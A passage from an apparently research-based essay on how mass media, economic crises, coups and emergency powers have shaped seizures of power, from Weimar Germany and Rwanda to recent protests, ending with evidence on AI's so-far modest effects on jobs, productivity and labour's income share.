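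The Weimar Republic's leaders made it easier for Hitler to take over the radio stations. In the second half of 1932, the government centralised Germany's regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and ordered them to carry a daily hour of ministers' speeches. The government meant to strengthen its own position, but within months Hitler controlled the system. Forethought has a similar worry about AI that governments adopt under emergency powers.

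Even full control of radio did not guarantee that propaganda would work. Adena and colleagues found that, later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts increased denunciations and deportations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but seem to have reduced them in places without one.

### An American priest on rented airtime

In the 1930s Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit who held no political office, attacked bankers, Communists and eventually Jews on a radio programme with about 30 million weekly listeners. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first but had turned against him by the 1936 election.

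*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) measured how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. Signal strength varied between counties, partly because of terrain, so Wang could compare similar counties with better and worse reception. In an American Economic Association interview, *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), he said that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's vote share by about 4% of its average. Roosevelt won 61% of the national vote, so that is a little over two percentage points.

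Wang also estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, against 6% to 20% in most studies of news media. Researchers usually calculate a persuasion rate as

persuasion rate = (change in votes ÷ change in listeners) ÷ share of people left to persuade.

In an invented example, a better signal brings in 10 more listeners for every 100 voters, and Roosevelt loses 1.7 votes per 100. If 61 of every 100 people would otherwise have voted for him, the persuasion rate is (1.7 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.61, or 28%. This result is only as accurate as the estimate of how many people listened, which signal strength doesn't measure. With 20 more listeners instead of 10, the rate would be 14%, which is unremarkable.

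The timing of another effect supports Wang's method. Cities with better reception of Coughlin's programme were more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, but only after the programme became more antisemitic in the late 1930s.

Coughlin was therefore probably very persuasive, but he never came close to power. In 1936 Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, while William Lemke, the candidate Coughlin supported, got about 2% of the vote. Coughlin also depended on stations that sold him airtime, and in 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters decided to take him off the air. Private owners could have misused their control over airtime, but in this case it meant that a demagogue could lose his audience without government action.

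### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. Its founders were extremists from the Hutu majority with close ties to the government. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April 1994, extremists took over the government in a coup, and soldiers, militias and civilians began killing members of the Tutsi minority. They killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. RTLM in effect became the new government's voice, urging Hutus to kill and making it clear that nobody would punish them.

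*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people took part in the genocide because of the station. Rwanda's hills block radio waves, so reception varied a great deal between neighbouring villages. The paper compared reception in each village with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence there. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12% to 13% more participants. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, made no difference.

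He attributes about 51,000 of some 509,000 perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was higher in the militias, at roughly 22,000 out of 77,000. About 16,000 of those 22,000 joined because a neighbouring village could hear the station.

The political scientist Scott Straus thinks that people have greatly exaggerated radio's role. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, gives several reasons:

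- The station probably couldn't reach much of the countryside, but people killed Tutsis almost everywhere.
- Most of the killing happened in April, and the most extreme broadcasts that survive are mainly from mid-May onwards. But only four of the 34 transcripts he examined are known to come from the worst weeks, so earlier ones may be missing.
- He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, and none named radio as the main reason they took part. Most said that officials or groups of violent men had recruited them in person.

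In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, republished in 2019, Straus still describes the effects of hate radio as marginal, though he accepts that broadcasts set off some attacks and emboldened hardliners.

The two accounts are closer than they look. When Straus asked perpetrators whether radio had led them to take part, 15% said yes, close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%. If a listener recruited someone in the next village, that recruit would probably have answered no, but would still count as one of Yanagizawa-Drott's spillovers. On either account, most of the killers would have taken part without the station.

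Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, makes a more basic objection, that reception at home doesn't show who listened. Farmers may have carried radios up to their fields, where reception was better, and people gathered in bars to listen. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also checked whether the reception data helped to predict which of two villages had more participants. The model was right 64.4% of the time with these data and 64.5% without them. Radio could still have caused 10% of the violence, because a cause of that size might barely improve such predictions, but the result suggests that 51,000 is a rough figure.

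The Hutu extremists didn't need the radio station RTLM to overthrow the government, because they controlled important army units. Straus thinks the station helped them dominate more moderate Hutus afterwards. They were still defeated in July 1994 by Tutsi-led rebels, who had a better army and have governed Rwanda ever since.

### Mobile phones, trust and protest

A radio station sends one message to everybody, but anyone with a mobile phone can reply or pass on a message. Governments therefore find it harder to use phones to broadcast their own message, though they can still censor phones or cut them off.

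In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the worldwide spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for everyday internet use. They used Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 to compare regions that got 3G earlier with regions that got it later. On average, 3G reduced people's confidence in their government.

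The effect was absent where governments censored the internet, and stronger where they censored the press and television but left the internet free. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread. Anti-establishment populist parties gained votes, but other opposition parties didn't.

Phone companies choose where to build first, so regions that got 3G early may have been changing in other ways. Losing trust in a government can also be reasonable. After the Panama Papers exposed politicians' offshore wealth in 2016, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt. If voters learn the truth about a corrupt government online, their distrust may make a democracy work better, though it can still help a demagogue replace that government.

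The best evidence on protest comes from Africa. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei matched maps of mobile phone coverage with records of protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so networks spread more slowly where storms were common, and Manacorda and Tesei used lightning frequency as an instrumental variable for coverage. Phones led to more protests, but only during economic downturns. They seem to have helped people with a grievance learn that others shared it and then act together. Most Africans with phones in those years used them for calls and texts, so this is evidence about communication in general more than about social media.

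The effect of mobile phones on violence varies from place to place. Danning lists studies that link phone coverage to more collective violence in Africa, but to fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq and less violent conflict in Myanmar. One explanation for the fewer attacks in Iraq is that phones let civilians report insurgents to the army without being seen.

In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. Digital media were often associated with more political participation and knowledge, particularly in autocracies and new democracies. They were also associated with lower trust, more polarization and more support for populists, particularly in established democracies. Many of the studies show only correlations. The review also covers attitudes and behaviour, so it can't show whether digital media make seizures of power more common.

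### After the protests in Bangladesh and Nepal

Some governments have lost power after protests that people organised online. In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of people who had fought for independence. Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet for days, and its forces and supporters killed hundreds of people. The protesters then demanded that she resign. By 5 August the army was unwilling to keep defending her, and she fled to India that day.

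Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, saying they had failed to register. Young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children displayed online. Police killed 19 people on the first day of mass protests. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day, as crowds set fire to the parliament.

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) attributes the fall of both leaders to young protesters using smartphones and social media. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because both leaders fell soon after trying to block the internet, and in Nepal the ban itself became a grievance. A government that can block the internet can still lose control of online communication if the block makes people angry enough.

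The protest leaders didn't seize power in either country. In Bangladesh, the army chief announced an interim government, which was led by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus and included some student leaders as advisers. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, Hasina's old rival, won the election in February 2026, while the students' new party won only a few seats. In Nepal, protesters debated on the chat platform Discord who should lead the country, and a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister. A newer party won the election in March 2026, and Balendra Shah, who had been a rapper and then mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister.

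Both armies could probably have taken power for themselves, as Egypt's did. Protesters who had organised partly on Facebook helped bring down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and in 2013 the army overthrew an elected president who had served for a year. People in all three countries used similar technology to bring down a leader, but what followed depended heavily on what the generals wanted.

New media can also help voters remove a leader. Feldstein and Joshi say that communication outside the state-controlled media contributed to the defeat of Hungary's government. But many governments are learning to control new media too. Feldstein and Joshi find that the average level of digital repression worldwide, on a scale that covers surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025.

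### Who gains from a new medium

An established power seems to lose support when it can't control a new medium, as happened to the Church in cities with several printers. The German government controlled radio from the start of its political use, and for more than three years radio helped it against the Nazis. Mobile internet didn't hurt governments that censored it. A common view is that new media weaken whoever controlled the old ones, and that a small group can then gain power by controlling the new ones. The first part of this view is too simple because established powers sometimes control the new medium too.

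Control of a mass medium can change quickly, as it did in Russia. In 1999 NTV, the country's only independent national television channel, criticised the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated in 2011 that access to NTV had cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points in that year's parliamentary election. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV. Television, which had helped the opposition, then helped President Vladimir Putin remove other checks on his power.

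The second half of the view holds for opinion but much less for who rules. Silvio Berlusconi, who built Italy's largest commercial television network, is perhaps the best example of an owner who gained power through his own channel. He became prime minister in 1994, months after founding his party. Danning cites research showing that places with early access to the network gave the party more votes. But Berlusconi won office in elections, and he left it when he lost them or lost his majority in parliament.

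People who took a state by breaking its rules usually held office or had an army before they controlled the new medium. Hitler was already chancellor when he took over German radio, and Rwanda's extremists had soldiers. The Anabaptists in Münster, who relied more on preaching and pamphlets, held one city for 16 months. Control of the media seems more useful for keeping power than for taking it, although coup plotters often target broadcasting stations early.

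AI might weaken this pattern. If people came to rely on chatbots for news, whoever controlled the chatbots would have a channel at least as powerful as radio. The chatbot company's systems might also replace some of the soldiers and police whom a broadcaster could only try to persuade.

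## How disorder turns into a seizure of power

If people who seize power usually already hold office or command an army, then whether disorder leads to a seizure of power depends on what presidents, ministers and officers do in a crisis. Researchers know most about coups, because each has a date and an outcome they can record. They know less about seizures by leaders already in office, which may be the greater danger in rich countries.

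### How often people seize power

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The attempts took place in 94 countries. Africa had 169 attempts and the Americas had 145, but Europe had only 12. A later tabulation of their data, *Coups and regimes*, lists 491 attempts and 245 successes in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). On average, a country had about a 4% chance of a coup attempt in a given year and about a 2% chance of a successful coup.

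These totals depend on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones since 1945, partly because it also counts self-coups. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders from the lists they started with. They also left out alleged plots, since a government can invent a plot to justify arresting people.

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become much rarer since, but they have returned in parts of Africa. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count 11 successful and five failed coups there between 2020 and December 2025. Soldiers in Niger tried again in August 2026, an attempt that Powell and Thyne have provisionally added to their data.

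Researchers disagree about whether one coup encourages another. Naunihal Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), argues that several coup-prone countries happened to have attempts at about the same time. Ben Hammou and Powell think plotters do learn from each other, but too slowly for most statistical tests to detect. Egypt's Free Officers overthrew their king in 1952, and officers in Iraq copied them only six years later, once the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero across the region. If plotters do learn this way, the first successful AI-enabled coup could influence plotters in other countries, who would see that it worked and how other governments reacted.

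Backsliding has become more common while coups have become rarer. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem project's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Together they have 41% of the world's people. The United States is one of them, and V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. The US score for how far Congress limits the president fell by a third in 2025, though its scores for elections barely changed.

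V-Dem relies on the judgements of thousands of experts, who may have become gloomier. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found little sign of a global decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. But a president can weaken a legislature for years before the effect appears in election results. V-Dem's list is probably better as a warning about particular countries than as a precise measure of democracy worldwide.

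### Why soldiers join a coup

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), the leading account of how coups work, draws on 471 coup attempts worldwide and 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. Singh argues that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is going to do, than like a battle or an election. The side with more guns or more public support therefore doesn't necessarily win. An officer who ends up on the losing side may be executed, whether he joined a failed coup or resisted a successful one. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers told Singh that they chose the side that seemed likely to win because they had their soldiers' lives to think of, and that their own politics had little to do with it.

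Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. This tactic explains why plotters so often head for the radio station, why most coups involve little fighting, and why generals succeed more often than sergeants. A general can call the other commanders to a meeting and present the coup as settled.

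Suppose an officer must decide whether to join, and values the four possible results like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | 4 | −10 |
| Officer stays loyal | −2 | 2 |

If the officer thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining is better when

4p − 10(1 − p) > −2p + 2(1 − p),

which is true when p is above two-thirds. In a calm country the officer might put p at 30% and stay loyal.

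Disorder can change both the officer's estimate of p and the payoffs. After weeks of riots in which some units have ignored orders, the officer might put p at 55%, which is still below the two-thirds needed to join. But a government in that much trouble may also be too weak to punish anyone severely. If the penalty for joining a failed coup drops from 10 to 4, the officer will join whenever p is above one-half, so 55% is now enough. In this example, the officer joins only because both changes happened. Each officer who joins also makes success more likely, which can persuade others to join.

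In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh says that plotters must first create doubt about who is in charge and then take charge themselves. In a country in turmoil, that doubt already exists. Protests can also give elites information they could not safely ask each other for. Brett Casper and Scott Tyson argue in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'état* (2014) that a large protest shows everyone in the elite at once how weak the leader is.

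Weeks of youth protests in Madagascar were followed by a military takeover in October 2025. An elite army unit called CAPSAT refused to act against the protesters and joined them. Within days President Andry Rajoelina had fled, and the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, had taken power. But Madagascar already had a history of coups, and the same unit had helped put Rajoelina in power in 2009. The United Nations' development agency separates the immediate triggers of such events from their deeper causes (UNDP, 2026), and the protests look more like a trigger.

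Controlling the news doesn't guarantee success. In Turkey in July 2016, rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. The coup had failed by morning. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their leader's hands shook at their televised press conference. In Niger in 2026, the state channel went off air for about an hour (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). Once the presidential guard was winning, the channel showed mutineers surrendering with their hands up (allAfrica, 2026, *Niger*). That broadcast may have shown any wavering units who had won, but the guard had also retaken an air base with Russian help, so the outcome depended partly on fighting.

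In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects that plotters may be able to make success look certain only when soldiers already think the government is illegitimate. Singh disagrees, and Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him as finding no reason to believe that officers hold back when the public opposes them. Ben Hammou and Powell give public opinion more weight. In Benin, support for army rule rose from under 11% in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third of the population, and soldiers attempted a coup in December 2025. The attempt failed within a day, so the example does little to resolve the disagreement.

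If Singh is right, job losses and public anger affect coups only when they change what officers expect each other to do. A country could be full of angry people and still be safe from a coup, as long as every officer was sure that the others would obey the constitution.

About half of all coup attempts succeed. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza attributes this to plotters waiting until their chances justify the risk. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and reveals little about the governments they attack. On this view, disorder could double the number of attempts while leaving the success rate at one-half, so the number of attempts is a better measure of the effect of instability.

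### What predicts coups

Coups happen mostly in poor countries. John Londregan and Keith Poole, in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Faster economic growth made coups less likely. A first coup made further ones more likely, a pattern they call the "coup trap".

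Researchers have since proposed dozens of other causes of coups, and a researcher who tries enough combinations of variables can usually make a favourite cause look important. To avoid this problem, Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt tested 66 proposed causes in *When to expect a coup d'état?* (2016). They ran about three million regressions on data from up to 164 countries, varying which other variables they included. This method, called extreme bounds analysis, keeps a cause only if it still matters in nearly all the combinations. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were among the few causes that did.

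The result for political violence is the most direct evidence that instability makes a seizure of power more likely. It is still a correlation, and a weak army might cause both insurgency and coups.

The result for growth also needs careful interpretation, because coups damage economies. Tucker and Aya (2026), in *Political Fragility*, estimate that a coup cuts growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year. If coups were equally likely in good years and bad, and growth would otherwise have averaged 4%, growth in coup years would average about 1.7%, and a careless researcher would conclude that slow growth causes coups. Londregan and Poole reduced this problem by using a model in which coups and growth could each affect the other.

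*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, describes a model built to predict instability two years ahead. The instability it covers includes civil wars and sharp turns away from democracy between 1955 and 2003, not only coups. The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether its neighbours are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. It distinguished countries that later became unstable from those that didn't with over 80% accuracy.

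Regime type was by far the strongest predictor of instability, ahead of economic conditions. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy divided into hostile factions, where the odds of instability were about 30 times those in a full autocracy. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* gives a plausible reason why regimes in between are so exposed, which is that they lack two protections. Voters in a full democracy can remove a bad leader, so soldiers have less excuse to do it, and a full autocracy can watch its officers closely enough to stop them plotting. Singh similarly attributed the coups of 2021 and early 2022 to earlier successful coups, low development, and regimes that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian, according to Inkstick Media (2022).

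Because instability is rare, most warnings from a model with 80% accuracy will be false alarms. If instability begins in 20 of 1,000 country-years, a model that is right 80% of the time, both for years with and without an onset, will flag 16 of the 20 but also 196 of the other 980. Only about 8% of its warnings will be followed by instability. Such a forecast is useful for deciding which countries deserve attention, but not for predicting that a particular government is about to fall.

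In these results, coups are more likely when growth is slow, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's view that rapid growth destabilizes countries. Olson could fairly reply that he was writing about revolutions, and that average income can rise while most households become worse off. But anyone who uses his theory to predict seizures of power still has to explain why fast-growing countries have had fewer of them.

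We can't tell from past data whether growth would still protect governments if most of the gains went to the owners of AI, and the same is true of high incomes. But a booming economy has not been a warning sign of coups, so the view that upheaval leads to coups has to depend on people losing work and income.

### When a crisis brings democracy

A crisis can also force rulers to share power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, ordinary people have less to lose from a strike or a riot during a recession, because they are earning little anyway. This briefly puts them in a position to demand the vote, which is harder for rulers to take back than other concessions.

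Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone tested how income affects transitions to democracy in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), using rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa as an instrumental variable for income. They found that drought led to more democracy, and estimated that a temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points.

That is a large effect, and it came from the same kind of shock that appears to encourage coups. The two findings are compatible, because a weak autocrat may fall to either a military coup or a popular uprising. Some coups also lead to democracy. Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974, and V-Dem dates the start of the great wave of democratization to that coup. Instability seems to make many kinds of political change more likely, so counting only the bad kinds exaggerates the danger.

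There are two reasons to doubt that an AI shock would create the same opportunity for democratic change. First, most of the countries that Brückner and Ciccone studied were autocracies, whereas the countries that lead in AI include old democracies, which have less room to become more democratic and more to lose. Second, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory works best for temporary shocks. If a lasting shock let people threaten revolt every year, rulers would have to keep their promises every year and would have less need to offer elections.

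Storms have had the opposite effect from drought. *Storm Autocracies* (2022), by Muhammad Habibur Rahman, Nejat Anbarci and Mehmet Ali Ulubaşoğlu, found that island countries became less democratic after severe storms. One explanation is that people need urgent help after a storm and will accept a government that takes extra powers to provide it. A disaster's effect on democracy may therefore depend on whether it makes people angry with their rulers or reliant on them.

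### Emergency powers

Most constitutions let a government suspend some rules in an emergency. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than at other times. If 4% of democracies normally began to decline in a given year, about 7% of those under emergency rule would.

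It is hard to tell how much of this increase the emergencies caused. A leader who already wants to escape the courts has a reason to declare an emergency. In June 1975 an Indian court ruled that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken electoral law and barred her from office. Two weeks later her government declared an emergency, citing internal disturbance, and jailed her opponents. Large protests had taken place, but she might well not have declared the emergency without the ruling. The crisis behind an emergency can also damage democracy by itself, for instance when an insurgency kills candidates.

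Leaders cannot cause storms, so the study of storms suggests that at least some emergencies do harm democracy, even if the 75% figure also includes leaders who were already planning to undermine it. Emergency powers can also protect a democracy. Germany's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used emergency decrees more than 100 times, many of them to defend the new republic against uprisings and hyperinflation, and parliament kept its role afterwards.

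There was little disorder in South Korea when President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup on 3 December 2024. He had been deadlocked with an opposition-controlled parliament when he declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Members climbed fences to get in, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. He made the attempt even though South Korea's income is several times the threshold above which democracies were supposed to be safe. It failed partly because he needed the help of soldiers, many of whom were reluctant and slow to use force. Forethought fears that AI would remove the need for soldiers' cooperation.

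### Germany from 1930 to 1933

Germany is the best-known case of an economic crisis that ended in a dictatorship. It also shows how many steps separated the two.

Germany's last government with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930, when its parties couldn't agree on who should pay for unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning chancellor. Article 48 of the constitution let the president issue emergency decrees, which parliament could cancel by a majority vote. When parliament cancelled Brüning's budget decree that July, Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

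Germany's parliament passed 98 laws in 1930 and five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to more than 50 a year. The larger moderate parties put up with this because they feared another election. Germany had become used to government by decree more than two years before Hitler took office.

Meanwhile the economy got much worse. In July 1931 Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, collapsed, and by early 1932 more than six million people were registered as unemployed. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth, 2022) compared places that had depended on Danatbank to different degrees. The Nazi vote rose more where the bank's failure did more damage, and most of all in cities with a history of antisemitism. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed Jewish bankers for the crisis. The failure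 of Dresdner, another big bank, also hurt local incomes but seems to have had less effect on the vote, which suggests that the Nazis gained from having someone to blame as well as from the losses themselves.

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King et al., 2008) found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis did best among people who were poor but working, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. Government policy also played a part. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021) found that the Nazi vote rose more in places where Chancellor Brüning's tax rises and spending cuts hit harder. Brüning imposed those measures largely by emergency decree.

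The Nazis won 37% of the vote in July 1932, but President Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler chancellor. The Nazis and Communists together now held more than half the seats, so no government could get a majority without one of them. Every chancellor depended on Hindenburg's signature, and a few advisers around the 84-year-old president came to decide who governed Germany.

One of those chancellors, Franz von Papen, made Hitler's takeover easier. On 20 July 1932 he used an emergency decree to remove the elected government of Prussia, the state where about three-fifths of Germans lived. His excuse was street fighting between Nazis and Communists near Hamburg three days earlier. The Prussian government had a large police force but chose not to resist, partly because it expected to lose. Six months later Hermann Göring controlled that police force, and he recruited tens of thousands of Nazi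 stormtroopers and their allies as auxiliary police.

The army's expectations also mattered. At the end of 1932 officers ran a war game in which Nazis and Communists rose at the same time during a general strike, and concluded that the army and police could not keep control. Papen had wanted to dissolve parliament and rule without it, but his ministers abandoned the plan when they heard the result, and he lost his post. Although the officers had not joined the Nazis, their doubt that they could defeat them left Hindenburg's circle with fewer alternatives to the deal it made with Hitler in January 1933.

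By the time Hitler took power, the Nazi vote had fallen to 33% and the economy was past its lowest point. Like Louis-Napoleon, he seized power after the worst of the disorder, and could do so because the crisis had already ruined the institutions that might have stopped him.

Hitler used emergency powers at once. After an arsonist burned the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Radio helped the Nazis in the election on 5 March, but they won only 44% of the vote. On 23 March, with stormtroopers inside and outside the hall, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws alone. The vote was 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The government had shut out all 81 Communists, but the act would have passed even if every absent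 member had come and voted no, because 444 is more than two-thirds of all 647 seats. Hitler needed the votes of moderate and Catholic deputies, most of whom had concluded that resistance was hopeless or that he would keep his promises to them.

Hitler had tried a more ordinary coup in Munich in November 1923, when hyperinflation had made the currency worthless and disorder was arguably worse than in 1933. But the local army commander turned against him overnight, the police opened fire, and the attempt collapsed within a day. He succeeded in 1933 by taking office first, so soldiers and police could support him by obeying orders.

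### Why most countries did not follow Germany

The Depression hit dozens of countries, and most that were democracies at the start remained democracies. American output fell about as far as Germany's, but American voters replaced their president in an ordinary election.

In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. Far-right parties that opposed the political system gained votes where the economy had shrunk, but a single bad year mattered less than several in a row. The effect was larger in countries that had only recently become democracies, already had a far-right party, and had electoral systems that let small parties into parliament easily. All three conditions applied to Germany, which gave a party roughly one seat for every 60,000 votes. Above all, the effect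 was large where governments let the slump continue.

This is fairly good news about technological shocks, because governments can affect how long a slump lasts. Sweden and the United States left the gold standard and spent more on relief, while Brüning kept cutting spending. The same shock also did more damage where democratic institutions were new, which supports Huntington and Boix. But Czechoslovakia, which had been a democracy only since 1918 and had very high unemployment, remained one until Germany began to break it up in 1938.

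The study explains votes for far-right parties, but several of the democracies that fell in those years did not fall to such parties. In March 1933 Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, used procedural confusion to stop parliament from meeting, then ruled under a law dating from the First World War. In 1934 the prime ministers of Estonia and Latvia declared emergencies and shut down their party systems. Estonia's leader, Konstantin Päts, said he was saving the country from a far-right movement that was likely to win the next election. In all three countries, extremists helped create the sense of danger that the sitting head of government used to take power.

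## How far AI has disrupted work and politics

AI has so far caused nothing like the job losses of the Depression, which put about a quarter of American workers out of work. But the upheaval view depends on the speed of change as well as its size. At the end of 2026, AI's abilities are growing extremely quickly, while its measurable effects on jobs are still small and fall mostly on young people looking for work.

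### Abilities that double in months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

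The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR estimates a task's length from how long people took to do it, but some people failed, and nobody completed some of the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) concluded from results for 26 AI systems that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

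A bigger problem for forecasts of job losses is that much paid work has no answer a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

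A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks. However, Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. METR's chart is therefore good evidence that AI will soon be able to do far more, but it is a poor guide to when employers will need fewer people.

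### Productivity and the workers' share

If AI were already replacing workers throughout the economy, output per hour worked should be rising unusually fast. American productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average since the 1940s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had put the previous quarter's rate at 1.4%.

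Annual productivity growth of 2.1% gives a rough limit on how much work AI has replaced. If AI had eliminated 5% of all working hours in a year and output had stayed the same, productivity would have risen by about 5.3%. The actual growth, which includes all causes, suggests that AI eliminated much less than 5%. The limit isn't strict, because firms may spend time reorganising before they see any benefit, which temporarily lowers measured productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor would also predict slow reorganisation.

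The share of income that goes to workers looks more alarming. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they were less than half. A different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

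Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline in labor's share of US national income to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was two decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused most of the decline. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things.

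The AI boom could also lower workers' share of income without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If workers earn 50 of every 100 units of income, and chip makers' profits then add two units to the total, the workers' share falls to about 49%. Whatever the cause, a falling share in a growing economy looks more like the early stages of gradual disempowerment than like upheaval.

### The jobs that employers stop advertising

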